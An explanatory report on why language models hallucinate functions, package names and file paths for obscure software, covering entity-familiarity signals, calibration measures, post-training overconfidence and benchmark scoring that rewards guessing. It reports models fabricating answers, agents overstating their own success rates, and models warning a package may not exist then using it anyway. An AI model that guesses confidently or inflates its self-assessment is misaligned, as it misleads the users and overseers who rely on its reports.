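Weak general programming skill does not explain the drop, since GPT-4o solved 90% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test. Model size mattered least for common functions. The larger DeepSeekCoder model beat the smaller one by 11 points on those, 47 on functions with 11 to 100 appearances and 30 on the rarest. OpenAI does not publish GPT-4o's training data, so the counts are only a rough guide to what it contains. But the StarCoder2 models were trained on The Stack v2 and show the same pattern.

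Some functions are rare because they are new, so part of the drop may come from knowledge cutoffs. Besides invented functions, the failures include calls to the wrong real function and calls with the wrong inputs. All 12 models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones probably do better on rare functions.

GPT-4o still got 39% of the rare calls right, probably partly because function names tend to follow conventions. Amazon's function for deleting a message is `delete_message`, and Microsoft's for deleting blobs (its term for stored files) is `delete_blobs`. A model can often work out such a name from the comment in the task.

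### Facts that a model has learned but cannot recall

A model that answers a question wrongly may still have the fact stored in its weights. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separately tested whether models had stored facts from Wikipedia and whether they could recall them. The strongest models had stored more than 95% of the facts in the test. Their errors were mostly failures of recall, especially for rare facts and for questions that reversed the order in which the training text presented a fact.

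Pellwire could cause this kind of failure. If its only page introduces `pwire-http` as "the package behind Pellwire", a model might connect the package to the project but fail to name it when a programmer asks about Pellwire. Reasoning before answering helped models recall more of what they had stored. But even rare facts on Wikipedia concern fairly prominent subjects, so the 95% figure probably does not extend to the install command of a library with one web page.

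## Whether a model can tell that it does not know

A model that never learned Pellwire's install command could still answer well by saying that it does not know. It can do this reliably only if something inside it differs between questions it can answer and questions it cannot. Researchers have looked for this difference by studying recognition and calibration. Recognition is whether the model has learned anything about the name in the question, such as Pellwire. Calibration is how well the model's confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. For example, when it gives answers like `pip install pellwire` a 70% chance of being right, they should be right 70% of the time. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. It may recognize PyTorch at once and still be far too confident about which file holds a minor PyTorch setting.

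### Declining as the default

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, handles questions about people. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that each correspond to a concept, and then strengthened or suppressed them to see whether the answer changed.

When the researchers had the model continue a sentence about which sport Michael Batkin plays, it wrote "pickleball". The model had learned nothing about anyone of that name, so it could only guess. When they asked it the same question as an assistant, it declined because a group of "can't answer" features was active. The conversation format itself activates these features for practically any question, so the model declines by default, and features for unfamiliar names activate them more strongly.

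A known name switches the default off. "Michael Jordan" activates features tied to the basketball player, which activate "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, such as chess.

The mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but does not know the fact it is asked for. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. His name had weakly activated some of the known-answer features, which was enough to prevent a refusal. The model declined to answer when the researchers strongly suppressed those features. It also declined, without any suppression, when asked about a less famous researcher. The model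 therefore uses recognition of a name as a rough sign that it knows the fact, and this works badly for obscure facts about famous subjects.

This account rests on a few examples in one model, and the researchers had to change the features far more than they normally vary. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features in the question about Jordan did not produce a refusal, so the account must be missing part of the mechanism.

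### Signals for known and unknown names

The Anthropic work built on *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), in which Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found similar signals in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Across all four subjects, some internal signals were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. The unknown-name signals were also more active for 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff.

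The researchers then asked the assistant version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. It refused almost all of them when they strengthened the unknown-name signal, and far fewer than it had without any change when they removed the signal from its weights. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. Because the signals came from the base version of Gemma, post-training seems to have trained the model to refuse using a distinction it had already learned in pretraining.

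Asking the model directly was less informative. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned toward "yes" even for names it did not know.

### A signal that does not reach the answer

Three studies from 2026 found that models often answer even when there is a signal that a name is unknown or a question is unanswerable. All three use AUROC to report how well a signal separates two groups. For real and invented names, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen real name gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen invented one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

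*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) mainly studied the assistant version of Gemma 2 2B. From the fifth layer onward, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity perfectly separated 50 questions about invented things from 50 about real ones (AUROC 1.000). Yet when asked about 100 invented subjects, the model fabricated answers for about 70%. The direction of internal activity that marked a name as invented was almost perpendicular to the direction that produced a refusal (about 83 degrees), so a strong signal along the first had little effect on the second. The angle was the same in the base model. Some of the invented names, such as the country Norlandia, are easy to spot, so the perfect detection is less impressive and the fabricated answers are more striking.

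Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured the choice between answering and declining just before the first word of a reply. They took the score of the most likely token that would begin an answer and subtracted the score of the most likely token that would begin a refusal:

Δ = z(answer) − z(refusal)

If Δ is positive, the model leans toward answering. In ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the sign of Δ matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time. Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models contained information about which questions they could not answer. But Δ was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B.

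Nguyen and colleagues also located the components that drive the choice between answering and declining. Those that push toward answering tend to act in earlier layers. Those that push toward declining act later and are often too weak to reverse the earlier push. A small classifier that read these components directly made the right choice 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the sign of Δ. It also cut refusals of answerable questions from 32% to 13%, so the improvement did not come from simply declining more often.

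Claude 3.5 Haiku declined by default unless it recognised a name, while these ten models tended to answer by default. Both accounts may be right, since they cover different models and kinds of questions, but declining is evidently not the default in every assistant. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) gives further evidence for this. Brzezinka asked 12 assistants about 1,200 real Polish people and places, from famous to obscure, and 240 invented ones. Internal activity distinguished real from invented names in all four model families, but only one model, Gemma 4 12B, declined to answer of its own accord. Qwen3 14B kept answering confidently and was right only 16% of the time even for the most popular tenth of the names.

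Brzezinka also found that in models with extra training on Polish text, the familiarity signal rose with a subject's popularity on Polish Wikipedia. In Gemma 4 and Qwen3 it hardly rose with popularity, though it still distinguished real names from invented ones. The signal might likewise mark an obscure software project's name as plausibly real without showing that the model has learned little about the project.

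Dasu and colleagues recorded replies in which a model warned that a package might not exist and then used it anyway. Such replies might reflect a gap between the model's internal signal that it does not know something and the answer it gives.

### A familiar name with an unknown layout

Errors about familiar subjects are harder to detect. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 factual questions and sorted the wrong answers by how much each depended on the name in the question. They blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the question and recorded how far the model's predictions shifted. If the shift was large, the model had drawn the error from something it associated with the name. For example, a model may give Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago instead of Honolulu because training text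 often mentions him together with Chicago. If the shift was small, the model had supplied a plausible city for somebody it had learned nothing about.

In Llama, detectors that used the model's internal state or its confidence separated errors without an association from correct answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but reached only 0.48 to 0.69 for errors based on an association. Cheang and colleagues conclude that these signals show whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. Similarly, a model trained to decline on errors without an association did so 82% of the time, but one trained to decline on errors with an association did so only 33% of the time.

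None of these experiments involved software projects, so what follows is inference. A question about a minor setting in PyTorch should activate the known-name signal, because PyTorch is famous. The model might then combine real PyTorch folder names into a path that does not exist, and internally this would resemble correct recall. The same model might decline a similar question about Pellwire, even though it has not learned the file's location in either project.

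A private project named after something well known could cause similar trouble. If a company calls its internal library Mercury, the name is familiar as a planet, a metal and a Roman god. It is unknown whether that familiarity would also stop a model from declining to answer.

The evidence on names that resemble a familiar one is mixed. In Gemma 2 2B, "Michael Joordan" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine" both activated the unknown-name signal, so resembling a familiar name is not always enough for a name to register as known. Dasu and colleagues likewise found that models rarely accepted misspelled package names. But nearly all the models they tested accepted `dotenv-vault-lite`, which combines ordinary programming terms. Either its familiar parts activated the known-name signal, or the unknown-name signal was active and the models answered anyway, as Gemma did for invented countries.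 Dasu and colleagues studied only the models' replies, so their results cannot show which explanation is right.

### What calibration measures

Calibration does not depend on what happens inside a model. It compares the confidence attached to many answers with how many of them are right. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p,

P(the answer is correct | confidence = p) = p

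This is much stricter than the condition behind the singleton bound, which only compares two large groups of texts.

The usual measure of the shortfall is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, often ten groups, and calculate

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 package names, each with a confidence:

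| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 5 points | 2.5 |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 15 points | 4.5 |
| 55% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 15 points | 3.0 |

The last column adds up to 10 points, so the ECE is 0.10. Accuracy is below confidence in every row, so this model is overconfident.

A model's confidence scores can have a low ECE without being useful. The model in the table was right 71 times out of 100. If it had given every answer a confidence of 71%, its ECE would have been zero, but the scores would not have helped a programmer pick out the 29 wrong names. Distinguishing right answers from wrong ones is a separate ability, which researchers again measure with the AUROC.

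### Three ways to obtain a confidence

Token probability is the most direct measure of a model's confidence. If the model gives `pellwire` a probability of 0.9 after `pip install`, that number can serve as its confidence in the name. In longer answers, averaging the probabilities can hide a single doubtful name. If 199 tokens of a program each have a probability of 0.99 and the token that begins an invented function name has 0.3, the average is still almost 0.99.

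Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model writes when asked how sure it is, such as "90%" or "fairly certain". The model generates this answer like any other text, so it may imitate how people talk about certainty. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) raises this concern and warns that calibration may carry over poorly to specialized subjects.

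Measuring agreement requires several answers to the same question. If a model gives `pwire-http` in seven of ten answers, its confidence in that name is 70%. Agreement exposes arbitrary guesses but not wrong guesses that follow a convention. A model that wrongly answers `pip install pellwire` ten times out of ten would get a confidence of 100%.

One widely used method, called P(True), combines the first two. The researcher shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and records the probability of the token for "true". The method comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). Galeone and colleagues cite that paper for the finding that models have broadly calibrated information about what they know.

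### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report is an early and much-cited source for the finding that a base model can be well calibrated and lose much of that calibration in post-training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested whether this still holds for newer open models, using a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. It took the token probability of each of the four options as the model's confidence in that option. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) for the base models and for the assistants made from them.

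| Model | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.25 |

On average, the expected calibration error rose by 15.8 points while accuracy improved by about 5. Post-training itself accounted for 13.1 of those points. The rest came from the chat format, which marks who wrote each part of the conversation. Within each family, the larger assistant was better calibrated than the smaller one.

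The chat format matters more when a model judges a finished answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each assistant the same answer twice, once as its own reply and once as part of the user's message. With every method, confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own reply, by an average of 16 points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for phrases such as "very high". A programmer who asks "Are you sure?" directly under a package name is therefore using the format that produced higher confidence. Pasting the name into a new question should give a more accurate figure, though the experiment used exam questions, not package names.

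Researchers only partly understand why post-training has this effect. Leng and colleagues, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that the reward models used in training tend to score confident replies higher whether or not they are correct. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces models' overstated confidence to a small set of components that respond little to whether an answer is right. Adjusting only ten of them improved calibration considerably. But the paper examined only post-trained models, so it cannot show that post-training created the problem.

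### Reasoning models and rewards for calibration

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, often with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. That reward takes no account of confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B in this way on questions that require combining several passages of text, some of which they had removed. They also trained a second version with a reward that included the model's stated confidence q, a number from 0 to 1:

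reward = c − (q − c)²

The value of c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, which gives p². The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting that probability honestly. If `pip install pellwire` has a 30% chance of being right, claiming 90% confidence gives an average reward of −0.27, while claiming 30% gives 0.09.

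| Model | Accuracy, training task | ECE, training task | Accuracy, six other tests | ECE, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the correctness-only reward, the calibration error (ECE) on the training task fell only because more of the answers were right. An accuracy of 63% with an ECE of 0.37 means that the model's stated confidence was close to 100% for practically every answer. On the other tests, where accuracy barely changed, calibration got worse. The calibration reward nearly removed the error on the training task and roughly halved it on the other tests, with little loss of accuracy. The remaining error of 0.21 on those tests is more relevant to an unfamiliar project, which is unlikely to resemble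 the training questions.

Such rewards have since become a busy area of research. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites 13 papers that add a calibration term to the reward, 12 of them dated 2026. *CALIBER* (2026) describes training a model to state its confidence before and after reasoning. The trained model's confidence rose more on questions it answered correctly than on those it got wrong, so the reasoning did affect the confidence it stated afterward.

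Reasoning does not always help in this way. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compares several training methods and finds that each makes a model's confidence reliable at a different stage. After reinforcement learning, confidence was most informative once the model had finished reasoning. After one form of distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger one, confidence was informative before the reasoning began, but later the model could be more confident in wrong lines of reasoning than in correct ones.

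### Calibration on code

The evidence on code is less encouraging, because a program can consist entirely of likely tokens and still fail. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a task that requires comparing every pair of items in a list. The model's average token probability was similar for a solution that did this and for one that compared only neighboring items.

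Researchers tested four open coding models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of short programming tasks, using 17 measures of uncertainty. These included token probabilities, disagreement between repeated answers, and ratings from a language model acting as judge. Even the best measure for each model and task set separated failing programs from working ones with an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.70, and which measure was best varied. Rescaling the confidence scores made them much better calibrated, but they then predicted success little better than the average pass rate did. Scores can be well calibrated without showing which programs will fail, as when a model gives every program 71% confidence and 71% of them pass. Prompts that invited the models to abstain did not reliably make them do so on the programs they got wrong.

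Scoring confidence separately for smaller parts of the code may help. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) tested 14 models on three code-revision tasks and found that fine-grained scores were better calibrated than a single score for the whole output. This makes sense for invented names, because the uncertainty is in one or two tokens and an average over the whole program hides it.

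Agents built on newer commercial models are also overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks require changes to several files. After each attempt, an agent estimated the chance that it had succeeded.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini | 77% | 22% |
| Claude | 61% | 27% |

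Adversarial instructions helped somewhat. Under an ordinary review, 72% of failed attempts received an estimate of at least 70%, compared with 45% under an adversarial review. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also finds that agents' confidence exceeds their success rate, but reports that confidence scores are still useful for ranking attempts by how promising they are.

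All of these studies measure whether code works or a task succeeds, not whether a particular package or file exists. The closest evidence on unfamiliar material comes from *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025), which gave six models multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. The models were more overconfident in rare languages such as COBOL and Ceylon than in Python or JavaScript, where some were underconfident. Part of this difference may be statistical, because a model that reports about the same confidence for every language will be most overconfident where its accuracy is lowest. Either way, programmers see confidence that falls more slowly than accuracy as the subject becomes rarer.

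### Calibrated on average and wrong about Pellwire

The definition of calibration groups answers by confidence, not by subject, so errors on rare subjects can disappear into the average. Suppose a model gives 1,000 file paths, all with a confidence of 80%:

| Projects | Answers | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 900 | 765 | 85% |
| Obscure | 100 | 35 | 35% |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

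The expected calibration error (ECE) is exactly zero even though the model is overconfident by 45 points on obscure projects, because it is slightly underconfident on the 900 famous ones and the errors cancel out. A published calibration score would not reveal the problem unless the testers reported obscure projects separately. Someone who uses the model only for a private codebase would see only the results in the middle row.

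Even if a model is calibrated on obscure projects, it may give `src/retry.py` a confidence of 35% and still print the path. Calibration makes the confidence accurate, but declining to answer also requires a rule, such as "answer only above 50%", and something that applies it. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that calibration training reduced a model's expected calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, while its accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%. The model still answered wrongly nearly two times in three, though with much less confidence.

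A calibration reward can favor a guess over a refusal. Under the formula that Damani and colleagues use, a guess with a 30% chance of being right, stated with 30% confidence, scores 0.09 on average. "I don't know" scores 0 if the scoring treats it as a wrong answer with zero confidence. The model would therefore learn to guess a file path and add that it is probably wrong, which helps a programmer only if the interface shows the model's confidence.

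## Why a model guesses instead of saying it does not know

A model that never learned where Pellwire sets its retry delay will often guess instead of saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues explain this by comparing the model to a student taking an exam that doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers. Pretraining leaves gaps in the model's knowledge, as the singleton bound implies, and the usual scoring gives the model no reason to admit them.

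Horokh and Rizzo (2026) open *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, with the question "What does PGGB stand for?", which they put to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek in November 2025. Two of the replies were the imaginary bandwidth and the investment fund described earlier, and DeepSeek's was "Perfect Guard Group Buy". An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, answered "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau". The letters' real meanings include the Production Guild of Great Britain, which works in film and television, and the PanGenome Graph Builder, a genomics program that users run under the name `pggb`. Someone who had seen the name in a colleague's code would have been asking about an unfamiliar software project, and the most useful reply would have been to ask where they had seen it.

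### What a guess is worth

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore has an expected score of p, which is better than zero however small p is. OpenAI gives the example of guessing a stranger's birthday, where a random date has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that under right-or-wrong scoring, declining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes about the answer.

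A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points and declining still scores zero, the expected score of a guess is

p − L(1 − p)

which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). Suppose a model gives `src/retry.py` a 30% chance of being the file that sets Pellwire's delay:

| Penalty L | Answering pays above | Expected score of the 30% guess | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
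| 0 | 0% | 0.30 | Guess |
| 1 | 50% | −0.40 | Decline |
| 3 | 75% | −1.80 | Decline |

A mild penalty can be enough. A guess with a 30% chance of being right lowers the expected score once the penalty L exceeds about 0.43 (0.3/0.7). Testers can get the same effect by giving credit for declining. If "I don't know" earns three quarters of a point, answering raises the expected score only when the answer has more than a 75% chance of being right, the same threshold as at L = 3.

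The rule helps only if the model's estimate of p is roughly right. An overconfident model that gives `src/retry.py` an 80% chance will name the file at all three penalties.

### How popular tests score "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards, as they stood in mid-2025. Only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. SWE-bench, the most relevant to programmers, gives a model the same score for saying it cannot fix a bug as for submitting a broken fix.

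Even WildBench, which has language models grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale, may reward made-up details. A reply that does not help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a fluent answer that names an invented file. Language models used as graders also sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, which further rewards guessing.

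The survey is small and somewhat dated. One of the four leaderboards stopped updating in 2025. Another, HELM, belongs to a collection of hundreds of tests. Some of these accept "I don't know" as the right answer, but the main leaderboard leaves them out.

A current example is the overall index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index combines nine evaluations, and 5% of the total depends on how rarely a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. Older leaderboards gave less credit for this. But the two coding tests, which make up a quarter of the index, still give no credit to a model that admits it cannot complete a task, even though a programmer would usually prefer that admission to a plausible change that does not work. Terminal-Bench counts a task only if every automatic check passes, and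 FrontierCode gives a score of zero to an attempt that fails any blocking check.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose putting a test's scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. A question might include the rule that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should decline if it is less than 50% sure. If there were no penalty, the question would include an instruction to make a best guess. Earlier tests with penalties usually applied them afterward, so the model could not adjust to them.

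Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers such as the years somebody held an office. They ran the test once with no rule stated and once with an instruction to guess.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
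| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the first round, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (the report that accompanies a model's release) shows a similar contrast, with o4-mini wrong on 75% of questions and the newer model on 26%. When both models are told that wrong answers carry no penalty, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. It had therefore been withholding some correct answers, but its caution was mostly justified. The instruction made it answer another 62% of the questions and raised its accuracy by less than 6 points, so fewer than one in ten of the extra answers was right.

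The main experiment tested whether scoring would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. In this method, a model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't. The table shows the results for four models, with the shares of wrong answers calculated from the paper's scores with and without a penalty.

| Model | Right answers, before and after the check | Wrong answers, before and after | Score at L = 1 with the rule stated, before and after |
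|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When no rule was stated, the check reduced errors in all four models, by about two thirds in three of them, but it also lowered accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the rule was stated, the check improved every model's score at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

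When wrong answers carry no penalty (L = 0), declining is pointless, so the researchers replaced the check with a step in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The gain at L = 0 therefore comes from having two attempts and is weak evidence about declining.

The models responded to the stated rule, but not enough. In all but one case they declined more often as the penalty rose, and just stating the rule at L = 1 raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18. Still, at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a model that declined every question would have scored higher.

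Like other measures of agreement, this check would miss a wrong guess that follows convention, such as `src/retry.py` for Pellwire.

### Does scoring explain training or only selection?

The argument is that benchmarks encourage guessing indirectly, by influencing developers' decisions. A score does not change a model's weights, and OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations", but developers use scores to choose training data, designs and methods, and to decide which version to release. A change that makes a model decline to answer more often and lowers its accuracy by a few points will look like a step backward.

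The experiment shows that accuracy scores would discourage such a change, but the paper gives no example of a developer who rejected one for that reason. OpenAI itself released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below o4-mini on SimpleQA. Companies that compete on the same leaderboards also produce models that decline to answer at very different rates, so they still have considerable freedom to choose that rate despite the pressure.

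The argument is stronger when the same right-or-wrong rule is the reward during training, because the scoring then changes the model's weights directly, without a developer having to read a leaderboard. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to a lucky guess and never strengthens "I don't know". The model that Damani and colleagues trained this way ended up almost certain of every answer.

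Other parts of post-training can encourage guessing. Developers usually show a model example answers, whose writers may know things the model does not. If an example gives `pwire-http` as Pellwire's install name and the model has never learned it, the training rewards a specific answer that the model has no basis for. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by training a model on a mixture of facts it already knew and facts it did not. The model learned the new facts slowly, and the more of them it learned, the more errors it made on facts it had known before. It seems to have learned, partly as a matter of style, to give definite answers to questions.

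Human raters may also encourage guessing. A rater who compares two replies about an obscure library may not have time to look up the package, and a complete answer with an install command seems more helpful than an admission of ignorance. Leng and colleagues found that reward models favor confident replies, whether right or wrong. This fits the explanation but does not show that raters caused the preference.

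The models that Dasu and colleagues tested hallucinated more when a request sounded like approved work than when it sounded like a casual question. The scoring argument does not explain this difference, because a test's scoring rule is the same for both phrasings. A general push toward helpfulness could explain it, if training on users' requests teaches a model to complete the work it is given.

### How often current models decline

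*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, introduced one of the few prominent tests that penalize guessing. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including software engineering. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point (L = 1) and declining scores zero, so guessing raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. The total runs from −100 to 100. When the test came out in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

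The test also produces a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

The denominator leaves out every question the model got right. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the remaining questions, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

This is why a model can lead on accuracy and still rarely admit ignorance. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and got 67.2% right, the highest accuracy it had measured until then. On the remaining questions its hallucination rate was 72.6%, which makes about 24% of all questions wrong. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, had an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%. Which of the two is better depends on the penalty:

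| Penalty L | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 65.4 | 67.2 |
| 1 (the test's own score) | 43.4 | 43.4 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −4.2 |

The newer model gained about as many right answers as wrong ones, so it leads on accuracy, ties when each wrong answer loses 1 point, and falls behind when each loses 3. The comparison is slightly less clear because Anthropic's safeguards passed 9% of the questions for Fable 5 to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

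Other leading models also give more correct answers but guess more often. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* describes GPT-5.5 as having more knowledge than its rivals but being less likely to say when it lacks an answer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher overall than Opus 4.8, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. Even a test that penalizes wrong answers will rank a model higher if its additional correct answers outweigh the penalties for its extra wrong guesses.

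A model can hallucinate less without becoming less accurate. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its accuracy rose by 4 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). OpenAI's figures are 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that the company changed these figures after the launch and later restored them. The two sets of percentages come from different tests, so they do not contradict each other, and both show a large improvement.

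Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026. The new version has 3,000 questions and leaves out many that most models could already answer, so its scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79% and a score of 67. The gap between those two figures implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it did not get right. So when this model lacks an answer, it still gives a wrong one more often than not.

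Two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have hallucination rates of 4%. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* reported a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro a year earlier, on the original questions. The questions have since changed, but that can hardly account for a drop of that size. Google has apparently found a way to make its models decline to answer, which is good evidence that developers can change the habit of guessing.

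None of these rates applies directly to a library like Pellwire. Artificial Analysis publishes charts of its software questions by programming language, but the colors in them only compare each model's score with the other models' scores. A reader can see which model does best in Python, but not how often any model guesses. The questions come from authoritative academic and industry sources, so they are unlikely to cover an obscure library and cannot cover a private one. Models also take the test without tools, whereas a programmer's assistant may be able to search.

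### What developers ask for

In their published instructions, developers tell models not to guess confidently. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, a model should express uncertainty or ask a clarifying question rather than confidently give information that may be wrong. Kalai and colleagues summarize the December 2025 version as ranking a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one.

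They also call the ranking vague, because any penalty above zero satisfies it. With a penalty of L = 0.01, a model should answer whenever it is more than about 1% sure, and with L = 99, only when it is more than 99% sure. Both models would comply with the ranking, but the first would name a file for Pellwire on very little evidence, and the second would hardly ever name one.

Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should be calibrated, expressing neither more nor less confidence than it has, and should acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance where relevant. This rules out both bluffing and disclaiming things the model knows well. Like OpenAI's ranking, the constitution does not set a level of confidence below which the model should decline to answer.

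In 2024, Anthropic used a more specific rule in its system prompt, the standing instructions that its chat application placed before each conversation. After answering a question about a very obscure topic, the kind that the internet probably mentions only once or twice, Claude had to remind the user that it might have hallucinated. Such topics are close to the idea of a singleton, and the rule would have covered Pellwire's install command. But the rule still let the model guess and only added a warning, much like the hedged compliance that Dasu and colleagues observed. It also relied on the model to notice that a topic was obscure, which is difficult with a name like `dotenv-vault-lite`.

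### When a guess is worth having

Declining to answer also loses some correct answers. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, the consistency check removed between 3 and 13 correct answers per 100 questions along with the wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.5 was already cautious and left about a third of the questions unanswered. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the question included an instruction to guess, so it had been withholding correct answers.

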